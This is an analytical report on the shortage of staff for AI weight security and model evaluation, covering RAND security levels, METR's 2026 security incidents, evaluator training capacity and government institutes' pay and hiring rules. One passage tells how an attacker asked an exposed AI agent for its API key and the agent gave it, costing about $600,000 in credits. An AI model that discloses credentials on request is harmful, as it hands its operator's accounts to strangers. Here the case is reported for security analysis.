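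Strong security also slows research and sales, and hiring more guards does not prevent this. At SL4, RAND's hardware limit on outgoing data applies to everything that leaves the protected equipment, including the answers that customers receive. RAND suggests a cap of 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year, although it says the right threshold needs more research. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1,600 bytes a second. A token of text takes up roughly four bytes, so the equipment could send out about 400 tokens a second across all users. A company might accept that limit for a single server, but if the protected equipment is a whole data centre, the model could serve perhaps a few dozen people at a time.

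Companies' leaders may be unwilling to accept lower productivity in exchange for better security. RAND found that the most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would greatly reduce productivity and collaboration, and Lahav reported that many companies worried about the cost of moving up a security level. He and Nevo wanted more work on the trade-off between security and productivity, because only preliminary estimates existed.

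SL4 also requires a company to let its security team veto decisions about products and networks, even commercially important ones. A company could hire all 100 people and still fall short of SL4 if its product managers could overrule them. Mitch and colleagues doubt that competing companies will do enough of this on their own. They studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that the bodies behind them had acted because they believed market forces would not produce adequate safeguards.

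Some measures need research before anyone can adopt them. One is the missing device for SL5. Another is SL4's required audit of the code built into all hardware, where RAND described graphics chips and network cards as a particularly large gap. Other firms make most of those parts, so an AI company cannot close the gap by hiring. Thiergart also listed as an open question whether a company could let customers use a model at all under SL5. Many of the people best qualified to do this research are the same specialists who are already scarce, so the lack of technology may partly reflect a shortage of people to develop it.

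Even the best-staffed organisations lose secrets. Lahav and Nevo pointed out that hacking tools belonging to the US National Security Agency, which employs many people with this experience, had leaked several times. Thiergart mentioned an engineer who left Google, a company widely regarded as a leader in security, with more than 500 documents about its chips. Both organisations are prime targets and would presumably have lost more without their experts, but these cases suggest that hiring experts is not enough on its own.

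The main constraint seems to depend on the security level. To reach SL3, a wealthy company needs one person with rare experience and a larger number of good security engineers, whom it can look for in a market where job postings have fallen. If it is still below SL3, it has most likely prioritized other work. At SL4, experienced people are scarce and the burden on research is high, and the public evidence does not show which holds companies back more. No amount of hiring would have been enough to reach SL5 in 2024, though more specialists might have shortened the time until it becomes possible.

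### Red-teaming and infrastructure security

Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, surveyed the AI security field in a post titled *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*. Chaver concluded that AI red-teaming, the kind of work that UK AISI's Misuse Red Team does, and tests of models' hacking ability are relatively well supplied with money, talent and attention.

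Chaver thinks the neglected work is securing the infrastructure on which models are trained and run. This includes protecting weights and algorithms from theft, checking what computing power is being used for, and detecting models running outside their developers' control. Chaver estimated that about 120 people had done significant work on these and two related problems with catastrophic risks in mind, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 people working full time. By comparison, the estimate for protecting critical infrastructure from AI-assisted attacks was 150 to 200 contributors.

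The difference is plausible because red-teaming is much easier to take up. Anyone with access to a chatbot can practise attacking it, and a university group can publish what it finds. But people can practise guarding weights against a determined thief only where there are weights worth stealing, which in effect means inside an AI company or a large cloud provider.

Chaver traced the gap to the engineering needed to turn policy researchers' goals into something companies or regulators can adopt. The policy research is in fairly good shape, and RAND's security levels already appear in the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Few organisations outside the AI companies do the engineering. Start-ups could do some of it, but they have to sell what companies want to buy today, and current demand may fall well short of SL5. According to Chaver, the field most needs mid-career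 security engineers from AI companies, large cloud providers or national security, along with people who know AI hardware and systems in depth and people who can write standards or persuade others to adopt them.

Chaver reached these rough estimates by listing organisations and guessing how many people at each worked on the problem, and described the investigation as "relatively shallow" and the conclusions as personal. This method misses unpublished work, which includes most security work inside AI companies, so the true number of people guarding weights is probably higher. Coefficient Giving also pays people to move into this field, which gives its staff a reason to look for neglected areas.

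Chaver was mainly estimating the need for staff. Some of that need corresponds to funded jobs, because several policy research organisations could take on more people, according to the post. In engineering outside the companies, many of the jobs do not exist yet, so more funding might be needed before more people can be hired.

### METR's two security incidents

Outside evaluators also hold sensitive information. The most sensitive of the four data categories in METR (2026) includes details of companies' model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. The next covers the outputs of unreleased models, and credentials for using those models or models whose safeguards are switched off. METR can use the models but doesn't hold copies of their weights. Even so, a thief with the right credentials could use an unreleased model until someone noticed.

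RAND's SL3 requires any supplier whose staff or systems could reach a company's sensitive material to be as secure as the company itself. A company that applied this rule to its evaluators would expect a small non-profit to match the defences of a business many times its size.

METR had taken security seriously before 2026. In February, it said that, among other controls, it required hardware keys for login, allowed only approved programs on staff computers, and used automatic alerts for suspicious activity. Staff referred to unreleased models by animal codenames, even when everyone in the conversation knew which model they meant. Outside experts regularly advised METR, and it had obtained SOC 2 Type I certification, a common attestation that an organisation has suitable controls.

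The first incident began the following month. A METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server and had put their control page on the internet behind a Google login. AI had written the page's code with little human checking, and a flaw in the code silently switched off the login, so anyone could use the page for several days. METR suspects that the attacker was scanning newly registered websites for hastily built AI tools. The attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, the code that identifies an account to a model provider, and the agent supplied it. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits on publicly available models.

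METR did not notice the attack sooner because its own evaluations use enormous numbers of tokens and often produce strange errors, so heavy use and failed requests did not stand out. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill or spending limit. The researcher had no access to sensitive data, and METR and its security consultancy, Calif, found no sign that the attacker got beyond that one key.

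In early May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to gain access to frontier models. METR then saw the hackers use AI agents to look for weaknesses in its public systems, try stolen passwords and attempt to trick staff into giving up their logins. METR shut down nearly all its public services while it investigated.

Around the same time, a bug in METR's public page for reading test transcripts could have exposed unpublished data, and METR had accidentally included some sensitive material in the database behind the page. METR took the page down in its first response to the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward. The hackers had probed the same page in passing, but METR found no evidence that they had discovered the bug or reached any private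 data.

METR is unusually frank about its errors, but it wrote the account itself and made minor wording changes after showing it to several AI companies. Calif's separate check of the March incident adds some assurance.

Neither incident called for the rare expertise that SL4 requires. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged that every class of attacker, including amateurs, could exploit exposed credentials and misconfigured systems, because doing so depends on the defender's mistakes. METR needed more hours of competent, ordinary security work, such as reviewing an app before it went online and putting alerts on every key.

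METR responded largely by adding people. By 30 July it had hired a security lead and bought more support from Calif, and it planned to hire a full-time security engineer. It had also separated its public websites from its internal systems and begun requiring a security review before researchers put an app online. METR's account omits when the search for the lead began and what the job pays, so the hire is weak evidence about a shortage, though it does show that METR could fill such a post at least once.

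A team of this size is far below RAND's minimum for SL3. That minimum of two dozen is the same for organisations of any size, so an evaluator with 100 employees would have to give almost a quarter of its posts to security, compared with one in twenty at a large company. RAND designed the levels for organisations that hold weights, and an evaluator that holds only keys and documents can reasonably do with less. It still needs engineers who know cloud systems well and understand how AI researchers work. These engineers resemble the people Chaver found missing from infrastructure security, and AI companies want them too.

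## Supervision capacity: why money does not quickly produce evaluators

METR hired a security lead in the summer of 2026, but its founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that too few suitable researchers were available, even though METR could raise enough money to grow to many times its size. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, reported that METR had 35 staff and advertised salaries of up to $503,000. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said that the lack of people already limited how many questions the team could study.

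Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes someone at METR who described it and similar groups as "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development. These groups were struggling to build tests fast enough, respond to AI developers' safety claims, and run all the assessments that companies and governments requested. "Under-resourced" could refer to money or computing power as well as staff, but Barnes specified that the limit was people.

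### Is METR short of people?

In June 2026, METR offered researchers base pay of $285,548 to $503,116, and said pay might be "much higher" for exceptional ones. Two months later, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* offered $402,048 to $578,583 to someone who had investigated severe security incidents from start to finish and understood how companies train and deploy frontier models. The job-board profile *METR — Unlimited PTO Jobs* lists a similar maximum for a chief information security officer.

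Whether METR faces a shortage in the strict sense depends partly on whether it pays the going rate. On its *Careers* page, METR promises base salaries competitive with those at leading AI companies. In an advert first posted in 2023, it compared its pay only with that of technology jobs in the San Francisco area, so it may have had to raise its offers since. But METR has no shares to give. Its president, Chris Painter, said that its salaries are close to the companies' and that the difference is the lack of shares. METR therefore offers less than the going rate to senior researchers whom companies would pay largely in shares, and part of its hiring difficulty is a pay gap rather than a strict shortage.

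Open posts are hard to interpret as evidence of a shortage. METR created its general advert for researchers in March 2026 and was still offering the same pay range for evaluation staff in August. But METR had merged several research roles into that advert and could hire any number of people through it, so its age is weak evidence of how long any one post stayed empty.

METR has also reported plenty of applicants. It credited "strong interest from candidates" for a successful spring in its *Progress Report March* (2026), which runs to June. It hired researchers from top doctoral programmes, gave permanent jobs to some of its best infrastructure contractors, and recruited an experienced chief operating officer. Barnes's complaint a few weeks later was therefore presumably that METR could use few of its applicants.

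METR expects most technical staff to be in its Berkeley office three to five days a week, although it sponsors visas and helps people move. A good evaluator who wants to stay in London could therefore work for UK AISI but usually not for METR.

METR has still grown. *Technical Recruiter*, METR's advert for its first dedicated recruiter, gave the staff as about 20 people in November 2024 or earlier. Reaching 35 by August 2026 means growth of at most 38 per cent a year. In November 2026, METR listed at least 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and policy staff.

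### The size of the field

Other outside evaluators are also trying to grow from a small base. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced a San Francisco office with three people, which the British organisation hoped to expand to more than ten by the end of the year. Apollo was hiring for many roles but also offered internal transfers, which would not increase its total staff.

Apollo had also moved its main effort from testing current models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend) to studying whether and how future models will come to scheme. Evaluations became its second priority. An evaluator can therefore grow and still have fewer people testing current models, if its researchers decide that other questions matter more. Government institutes have more staff to divide among such questions, since UK AISI has about three times as many technical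 staff as METR has staff in total.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), the most recent count of the wider field, estimates how many full-time equivalents worked at organisations that focus on the safety of highly capable AI or contribute significantly to it. It gives about 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Technical staff therefore grew by 26 per cent a year, though a curve fitted to the longer run of data gives 21 per cent. Meanwhile, OpenAI alone had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000.

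The count is probably too low. One reader thought dozens of organisations were missing, and the author agreed to add those the reader had named. Private work inside AI companies is also hard to see from outside. But much technical safety research has little to do with testing models for dangerous abilities, so experienced evaluators are only a fraction of the 600.

### Why able juniors wait outside

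MATS Research, which runs fellowships that pair newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. It attributes slow growth to limits on supervision capacity, the number of newer staff that experienced staff can train and direct without quality falling.

Many talented juniors want to enter the field, according to MATS, but each senior researcher can guide only a few of them well. An organisation that hires beyond that limit gets worse work, even if it has the money. Organisations therefore look for people who can choose a research question, investigate it and judge the result on their own, and most of those people are already senior. The juniors who would become future supervisors have trouble getting a first job, so the shortage of supervisors persists.

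Scarce supervision also makes hiring mistakes more damaging. If a senior researcher can supervise three juniors, one poor hire takes up a third of that capacity until they improve or leave, and a stronger candidate may take another job in the meantime. MATS found that employers therefore put most weight on having worked with a candidate, or on a recommendation from a colleague whose standards they know. Ordinary references carry little information because, as one interviewee said, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

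A candidate without those connections may be just as good but is much harder to assess. This helps explain how METR could have strong interest from applicants but too few people it could use. It also means an organisation can misjudge how scarce talent is, since it never finds out how well rejected applicants would have done.

MATS's interviewees found research taste the most elusive skill. It includes picking promising questions, keeping a project to a sensible size and deciding what to drop. For an evaluator, that might mean seeing that a surprising score deserves two days of transcript reading, or that a new test will be obsolete before it is finished. A senior colleague can teach this by going through such decisions as they come up, which takes both people's time.

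Newcomers can learn some of the work only inside an AI company. According to MATS, frontier companies have one group that researches safety methods and another that builds them into products, where a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. The companies fill these product jobs mostly from their own engineering staff, so outside evaluators have few places to find people who know how safeguards work in practice.

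MATS's account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It synthesises impressions from one person's interviews with organisations that MATS chose from its own knowledge of the field. It does not report how many interviewees described the limit, how many juniors a senior can supervise, or how many good candidates employers turned away. The interviewees were employers and funders, so the account lacks the views of rejected candidates. The interviews covered AI safety in general, with fewer on policy work, and evaluation may differ from other technical research.

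MATS also has an interest in the result. It runs fellowships, was asking for donations, and concluded that fellowships play a crucial role because they let employers watch candidates at work. The conclusion may still be right, but employers could be equally choosy for other reasons, such as a fixed number of posts, high salaries that make each hire a large commitment, or confidential work that makes them cautious about strangers. Limited supervision capacity is the likelier cause where an employer has money for junior posts but leaves them empty, which MATS says happens.

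MATS found that some larger, well-established organisations were an exception. They clearly had the capacity to take on more people, but internal headcount rules prevented it, so they could grow as soon as those rules changed. MATS does not name these organisations. They may include some AI companies or some government bodies, whose hiring rules are a separate constraint.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator has ten senior staff and money to hire as many juniors as it likes. Each senior trains three juniors for three years. Half become senior and stay, and the others leave or never reach that level. The organisation then has the original ten seniors and 15 new ones.

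If S is the number of seniors at the start, j the number of juniors each trains, p the share who become senior and stay, and T the length of training in years, then:

seniors after T years = S(1 + jp)

growth a year = (1 + jp)^(1/T) − 1

With j = 3, p = 0.5 and T = 3, the number of seniors grows by a factor of 2.5 in three years, or about 36 per cent a year. At that rate it doubles every two and a quarter years and grows from ten to 100 in seven and a half years. A donor who gives money today sees no new seniors until the end of the third year.

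Spending more on junior posts may not speed this up. Suppose the donor pays for 60 juniors, so that each senior supervises six. If the thinner supervision halves the share who become senior and stay, to a quarter, the organisation gains 15 seniors and again ends up with 25, after paying twice as many trainees.

Other changes do matter:

| Case | Seniors when training ends | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
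| Original example | 25 | 36% |
| Only a third of juniors become senior and stay | 20 | 26% |
| Each senior can train four juniors equally well | 30 | 44% |
| Training takes two years | 25 | 58% |
| Four more seniors join from elsewhere at the start | 35 | 52% |

These numbers are invented, and the results depend heavily on them. METR's growth of up to 38 per cent a year is close to the original example, but that is a coincidence, because METR's figure counts all staff, including experienced people hired from outside.

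The example also leaves out the work that seniors would otherwise do. If each junior takes one day of a senior's week, a senior with three juniors has two days left, and ten such seniors have 20 days a week for testing models instead of 50. Juniors make up for some of this, and for more of it as they learn. Still, an organisation with urgent evaluations to run has a reason to take fewer trainees, which leaves it with fewer seniors three years later.

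METR faces this choice. Its forensics advert describes investigators spending up to several weeks inside an AI company, probably with one to four colleagues. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported a larger team in October, about a sixth of METR's staff. People on these assignments can presumably give little help to juniors in Berkeley, particularly if what they see is confidential. But a junior who goes with them may learn more in a month than in a year of practice tests.

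### Does more money help?

According to one argument, more money will not help soon because evaluating frontier models well takes experience, which newcomers gain only by working closely with someone who already has it. Each experienced person can teach only a few newcomers at a time, and training takes years. The argument also depends on there being no pool of trained people elsewhere. If these premises hold, extra money would raise salaries or go unspent.

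Some evaluation work needs experienced people who don't have to be experienced evaluators. METR's infrastructure engineers keep many thousands of test environments running at once, which resembles the work of cloud engineers at other companies. In the spring of 2026, METR promoted contractors into such jobs and said it was mainly hiring people to run and improve its existing evaluations, for which it wanted execution and software engineering skills more than research science. Money can buy a good deal of this work, which frees senior staff to design tests and interpret results, tasks that are harder to hand over.

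However, METR is competing with much of the field for people who can run experiments quickly. MATS found that in late 2025, technical organisations most wanted researchers who could carry out an established programme.

The claim that newcomers need close supervision seems right for most recent graduates but much weaker for people from neighbouring fields. An experienced machine-learning researcher already knows how experiments go wrong, and may learn evaluation in months instead of years. Some new programmes skip the slowest part of training by recruiting experienced people. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists a paid residency at Anthropic, lasting six weeks to six months, for established technical leaders, and a paid fellowship called M3 for senior security professionals. Both were too new to show how many of their participants go on to work in evaluation or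 model security.

Money can also help each senior researcher supervise more people. Managers, recruiters and operations staff take over administrative work, and METR hired several such people in 2026. METR also offers staff a budget for management coaching. In the example, going from three juniors per senior to four raises annual growth from 36 to 44 per cent, so even small improvements are worth paying for. There is a limit, because someone still has to read the juniors' work and explain what is wrong with it.

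Fellowships spread supervision across organisations. A fellow's mentor may work at a company, a university or another non-profit, so an evaluator can later hire someone whom others have partly trained. MATS reports that 80 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and that 10 per cent founded organisations. Some of them would have entered the field anyway, and MATS is prestigious enough to choose strong applicants, so other fellowships may do less well. The mentors also come from the same small group of senior people, and mentoring fellows leaves them less time for their colleagues.

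Even a large gift to fellowship programmes takes time to work. The programmes usually recruit once or twice a year, and by October 2026 many had already closed applications for the winter. People MATS interviewed thought that three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

Some of them nevertheless suggested work trials of about four weeks, solely to find out who can do the job. They expected this to let organisations assess four to five times as many candidates. Replacing a three-month project with a four-week one gives only about three times as many places, so the rest of the gain would have to come from spending less senior time on each person. Because a trial doesn't train anyone, it would help mainly if good candidates are being overlooked, as MATS's account implies.

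METR seems to have moved in the opposite direction. Its general advert from 2023 describes trials of one to four weeks, while its careers page now gives about two days as typical. Short trials suit the experienced people METR most wants, since few people with a job can take a month off. A two-day trial tells METR less about a beginner, which is another reason to prefer candidates with a track record. An easier remedy, proposed by MATS's interviewees, is for each fellow's mentor to write a standard assessment of qualities such as research taste and independence, which later employers could compare.

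Universities could supply part-time assessors. Checking the statistics behind a time horizon, as ErnestScribbler did, takes data and time but little experience of running models, and a microbiologist can judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work. Fifty academics each giving one day a week would equal ten full-time staff. If each academic needed half a day of a senior's time every week at first, supervising them would occupy five full-time seniors, whereas ten full-time recruits needing a day each would occupy two. Part-timers therefore suit narrow tasks that need little explanation. The evaluator would also have to arrange secure access to confidential material for each person, however few hours they work.

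In *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law professor whose courses at the University of Texas cover some of the skills auditors need, says that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions involved. The article reports that training more of them may take longer than many people realise. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs standards for AI audits, says the problem is not insurmountable if people make a concerted effort, which is consistent with training being slow.

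The argument's least convincing assumption is that no trained people are available elsewhere. Many work at AI companies, and some of them move. The economist Tom Cunningham came to METR from OpenAI (METR, *November 2025 Progress Report*, 2025), and in September 2026 Benton (2026) described his own move to METR in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. In the example, a senior who arrives on the first day starts working and training juniors immediately, so each one is worth 2.5 seniors after three years.

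It is not known how many more would come. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 warning that AI might be developing faster than people could control it. If 2 per cent of them joined METR, it would gain 26 people, on top of a staff of 35 that summer. Signing a letter is much easier than giving up shares, and many signatories may have the wrong skills. Even so, a small change in willingness to move would matter a great deal to an organisation of that size.

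Painter thought clear rules would produce such a change. If the industry settled on common standards or government set firm regulation, he said, more company employees might join METR, and the field could grow very quickly. His colleague Barnes described the supply of people as METR finds it today, while Painter described how it might respond if the career looked more secure, so the two may not disagree. If he is right, a law could help recruitment as much as a large donation.

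Money is most likely to help soon if it goes to experienced people and to staff who free up their time, though matching a senior researcher's shares could force an evaluation organization to raise its existing staff's pay too. Hiring more juniors helps later, and only up to the number that seniors can teach.

### Whom METR hires

Hiring experienced people adds less to total effort if they were already doing similar work. In an online discussion, Barnes said that only two or three of METR's employees had been working full-time on technical AI safety when METR hired them, and that METR kept track of this because it did not want to pull people away from other good work.

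A critic disagreed, having recognised about half the names on METR's staff list as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years, and gave more than a dozen examples. They had been doctoral students, research fellows or grant-makers in the field, and the critic thought most would be working on a related project if METR did not exist.

Barnes replied that, of the people named, some had come to METR partway through a doctorate or straight from an undergraduate degree, and others had worked in policy or on grants. Few had therefore left a full-time technical safety job. By contrast, Barnes listed about 30 people at Anthropic who had done several years of full-time technical safety work before joining. Another participant agreed that METR had done little harm to the supply of technical researchers and that Anthropic had done a great deal.

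The two sides were partly counting different things. Barnes counted technical researchers, because most of METR's jobs are technical. The critic also valued people who can found organisations, manage them or explain the subject to the public, and believed that METR had taken many of them. The answer depends on what METR's staff would have done otherwise, which neither side could show.

If Barnes's count is roughly right, METR built one of the best-known evaluation teams in the world mostly from people who had never held a full-time job in technical AI safety, so the pool it can hire from is much larger than the 600 people who have one. However, many of these hires had followed the field for years as students or in related jobs, so they may have been partly trained before METR hired them.

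## Pay gaps and hiring rules in government institutes

Government institutes recruit from the same small group of experienced people as METR, but have less freedom over pay and hiring. A pay gap is the difference between what an employer offers someone and what that person could earn elsewhere for comparable work, counting bonuses, shares, pension and tax as well as salary. Government teams can be understaffed for other reasons, though the pay gap often gets the blame. Hiring may take so long that candidates accept other jobs. Rules on nationality or security clearance may exclude people who would have accepted the salary. The government may also never have funded the posts.

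Higher salaries would attract some of the people put off by low pay, but they would not shorten a six-month hiring process or make foreign candidates eligible.

### What each employer offers

Salary is often the smaller part of pay at AI companies. Transformer's September 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that technical staff at the top companies can easily receive packages worth $1 million or more, and in some cases hundreds of millions. If the companies pay salaries close to METR's, which reach about $503,000 for researchers, shares and bonuses make up about half of a $1 million package and about five-sixths of a $3 million one.

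Shares can also grow in value. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and in May 2026 looked likely to be worth $900 billion soon. At that valuation, $100,000 of shares from the start of 2023 would be worth $22.5 million, less any dilution from new shares. Newcomers cannot expect the same, since another rise of that size would take Anthropic to about $200 trillion. The pay gap is therefore widest for people who joined a company early, who are also among the most experienced.

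Public service can mean giving up existing shares as well as future ones. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who co-founded and chairs UK AISI, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest.

In the United States, the pay scale that covers most white-collar federal staff had a ceiling of $195,200 in 2025. The most recent public figures for each employer are:

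| Employer | Annual pay | In US dollars | Date | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top AI companies, technical staff | Often $1 million or more | Same | 2025 | Salary, bonus and shares |
| METR, researchers | $285,548–$503,116 | Same | June 2026 | Base salary; METR has no shares to give |
| UK AISI, research scientists and engineers | £65,000–£145,000 | About $87,000–$195,000 | September 2026 | Base salary and technical allowance, before pension |
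| EU AI Office, advertised posts | About €46,500–€101,500 | $55,000–$120,000 | 2025 | Salary, on which staff pay little tax |
| US federal government, general pay scale | Up to $195,200 | Same | 2025 | Salary with local supplement; some special hiring powers allow more |

Someone who left a $1 million annual package for a two-year post at the top of UK AISI's pay scale would give up about $1.6 million before tax.

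Lower taxes for EU staff make up part of the large gap between the EU's pay and the UK's. A job taxed at an average of 35 per cent would have to pay about $185,000 to leave someone with $120,000. This comparison overstates the advantage because EU staff do pay some tax, but the best-paid posts in Brussels are probably still worth nearly as much as those in London. Pay alone is therefore a poor explanation for the two institutions' different hiring records.

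### The United Kingdom

The UK government got round its own pay scales at UK AISI by adding a "technical allowance" to base salary. In the institute's red-team advert, which closed in September 2026, the highest level carried a base salary of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395, nearly half of the total. According to UK AISI's careers page, the allowance is ordinary salary under a civil service name, and staff can spend it as they like. It does not count towards a pension. The institute contributes 28.97 per cent of base salary, which is about £21,600 a year at the top level, compared with about £42,000 if the whole salary counted.

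UK AISI has used the allowance to bring total salary to a fixed range. An earlier advert, copied on the job site Jobijoba, offered £65,000 to £75,000 at the lowest level, the same as the 2026 advert. Between the two, the base salary rose by £4,130 and the allowance fell by the same amount. Recruits at that level gained a slightly better pension but no increase in total salary, so inflation has reduced the real value of their pay.

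The institute could afford to pay more. If all of its 100 or so technical staff earned £145,000, their salaries and pensions would cost about £16.7 million a year, a quarter of its £66 million budget. Doubling the salaries would add £14.5 million a year. The government has announced an additional £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), which would cover that increase for eight years. The government presumably set the pay ceiling to limit how much more the institute's staff can earn than other officials.

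Slow hiring needed a different remedy. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment to the British civil service, normally requires a fair and open competition for each post. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) reports that the institute approached the Commission in 2024 because the people it wanted to hire were used to starting work about a week after applying.

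The law lets the Commission exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. The science department, which then housed the institute, argued that the team had an urgent goal and needed skills that could not be found elsewhere in government. The Commission agreed to try a "class approval", under which a department may make several such appointments without seeking approval for each one. In return, the institute had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on whom it had hired. The Commission later allowed more of these appointments and extended the approach to other organisations.

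The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) shows how much the institute relied on this. It lists 33 appointments that departments reported between April and October 2025. Fifteen were at the institute, and the other 18 were secondments, in which an outside employer lends someone to government. The institute's 15 included its heads of testing and alignment and its chief information security officer, as well as software engineers, whom the civil service would not ordinarily pay at that level. The list covers only senior-paid staff and leaves out names that departments withhold, so the institute may have hired many more people this way.

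All 15 appointments were for 24 months. If every technical employee were on such a contract and left when it ended, the institute would have to hire about 50 people a year to stay the same size. Some will stay on. But newcomers take three years to train in the worked example for evaluators, so a senior on a two-year contract could leave before the juniors they supervised were ready.

Short contracts also conflict with security vetting. UK AISI can hire almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsors visas, which greatly widens its pool of candidates. But the counter-terrorist check and the next level of clearance usually require at least two years' recent residence in the UK, and the highest level usually requires ten. A researcher who moved from San Francisco on a 24-month contract would become eligible for the lower clearances at about the time the contract ended. The red-team job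 advert states a strong preference for candidates eligible for the counter-terrorist check.

The arrangement has nevertheless attracted technical staff. The AI Security Institute opened in late 2023 and had about 250 staff by August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. Its 2026 *Chief Research Officer* advert put the technical staff at more than 100 and called them the largest government technical team in the world working on AI safety and security. The New York Times reported that many had turned down multimillion-dollar packages for what some called a government "tour of duty". The institute also pays specialist recruiters to find people who, in the words of one of its job adverts, "would not normally be available to government".

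Job listings provide little evidence that the AI Security Institute has money for posts it cannot fill. Its *Current openings* page had only eight listings in October 2026, and at least four of them invited expressions of interest instead of advertising a specific job. Leaders may be harder to find than engineers. One of those four listings was for a research director, the institute was also advertising for a chief research officer, and it had an interim director in May.

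Britain's hiring success is therefore mostly a result of policy. A wide pay gap remains, but a team of 100 needs only 100 people willing to accept it. The same offer is much less certain to fill 500 posts, because each further recruit would have to come from people who care less about the mission or would lose more by moving. The arrangement also depends on continued political support. Computer Weekly reported that a minister told Parliament in July 2026 that the institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The Commission had granted the exceptions to the science department, so that office will presumably need a similar agreement.

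### The European Union

The EU AI Office has more legal power than UK AISI but has had more trouble hiring. When Transformer examined it in September 2025, it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. It had attracted some strong people, including a researcher from Oxford and RAND, one from Google, and one from UK AISI, but at least two of its staff had moved to UK AISI that year.

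The European Commission's AI Office missed its hiring target. Before the office's enforcement powers began in August 2026, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in a parliamentary answer that it employed more than 140 people, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The office had therefore probably gained about 15 people, net of departures, in the time it had meant to recruit 35. More than 40 of its staff worked in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

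Leadership posts took longest to fill. Applications for the office's lead scientific adviser, who was to evaluate general-purpose models, closed in December 2024. Nine months later, that post and the post of head of the safety unit were still empty. By the start of August 2026, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser.

Transformer's interviewees blamed the rigid pay scales and a hiring process that took several months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, said potential recruits took other jobs while they waited. A faster process would have kept some of them without raising the salary.

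The nationality rule may matter more than either. Everyone who works at the Commission must be an EU citizen, and the Commission also faces informal pressure to balance its staff across the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal, who studies the AI workforce at the think tank Interface, said the pool of European AI specialists is very small. Many of those in demand move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

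These limits multiply, so a hiring rule can make a moderately scarce skill look almost unobtainable. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people in the world could do a senior evaluation job. If 15 per cent are EU citizens, a third of those would live in Brussels, and a third of those would accept the pay, the office has about 17 candidates. Doubling the proportion who accept the pay gives 33. Dropping the citizenship rule instead gives 111, though that is generous, because people from outside Europe are probably less willing to move to Brussels.

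Staffing also depends on how many people the office has money to employ. The two units most involved in supervising general-purpose models, one for regulation and compliance and one for the risks of the most advanced models, had 71 staff in total when enforcement began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). The Commission expected about 40 more posts to become available in 2027.

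Those posts would bring the units to about 111. The think tank Pour Demain called for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, as Christoph reported in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had earlier wanted at least 200 in the compliance and safety units. Both numbers are estimates of need, not plans for funded posts. The comparison is also rough because some of the 71 work on parts of the AI Act unrelated to frontier models.

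Filling even the 40 posts in a year would be ambitious, because it would mean growth of 56 per cent, compared with at most 38 per cent a year at METR. If the recruits are mostly juniors, the units' experienced staff would have to train them during the first full year of enforcement. Outsiders can do part of the work, because the AI Act lets the office appoint members of a scientific panel to evaluate a model, and the Commission has set up a panel of 60 independent experts. But panel members are not full-time staff, and Christoph thinks the pool of independent people qualified to assess frontier models is even smaller than the office's own staff.

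Scarcity explains more of the hiring difficulty in the EU than in the UK, but much of it is a shortage of Europeans willing to live in Brussels. The UK hired faster with only somewhat better pay, more money at the start, and almost no nationality rule for technical staff. If the EU changed its citizenship rule, it would learn how much of its difficulty came from the wider market. Until then, the Commission's unfilled 2025 hiring plan is better evidence about its rules than about the supply of evaluators.

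### The United States

The US government's centre for testing AI models is part of the Commerce Department. In 2026 the Trump administration renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget was $10 million in fiscal 2026, unchanged from the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts that at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget.

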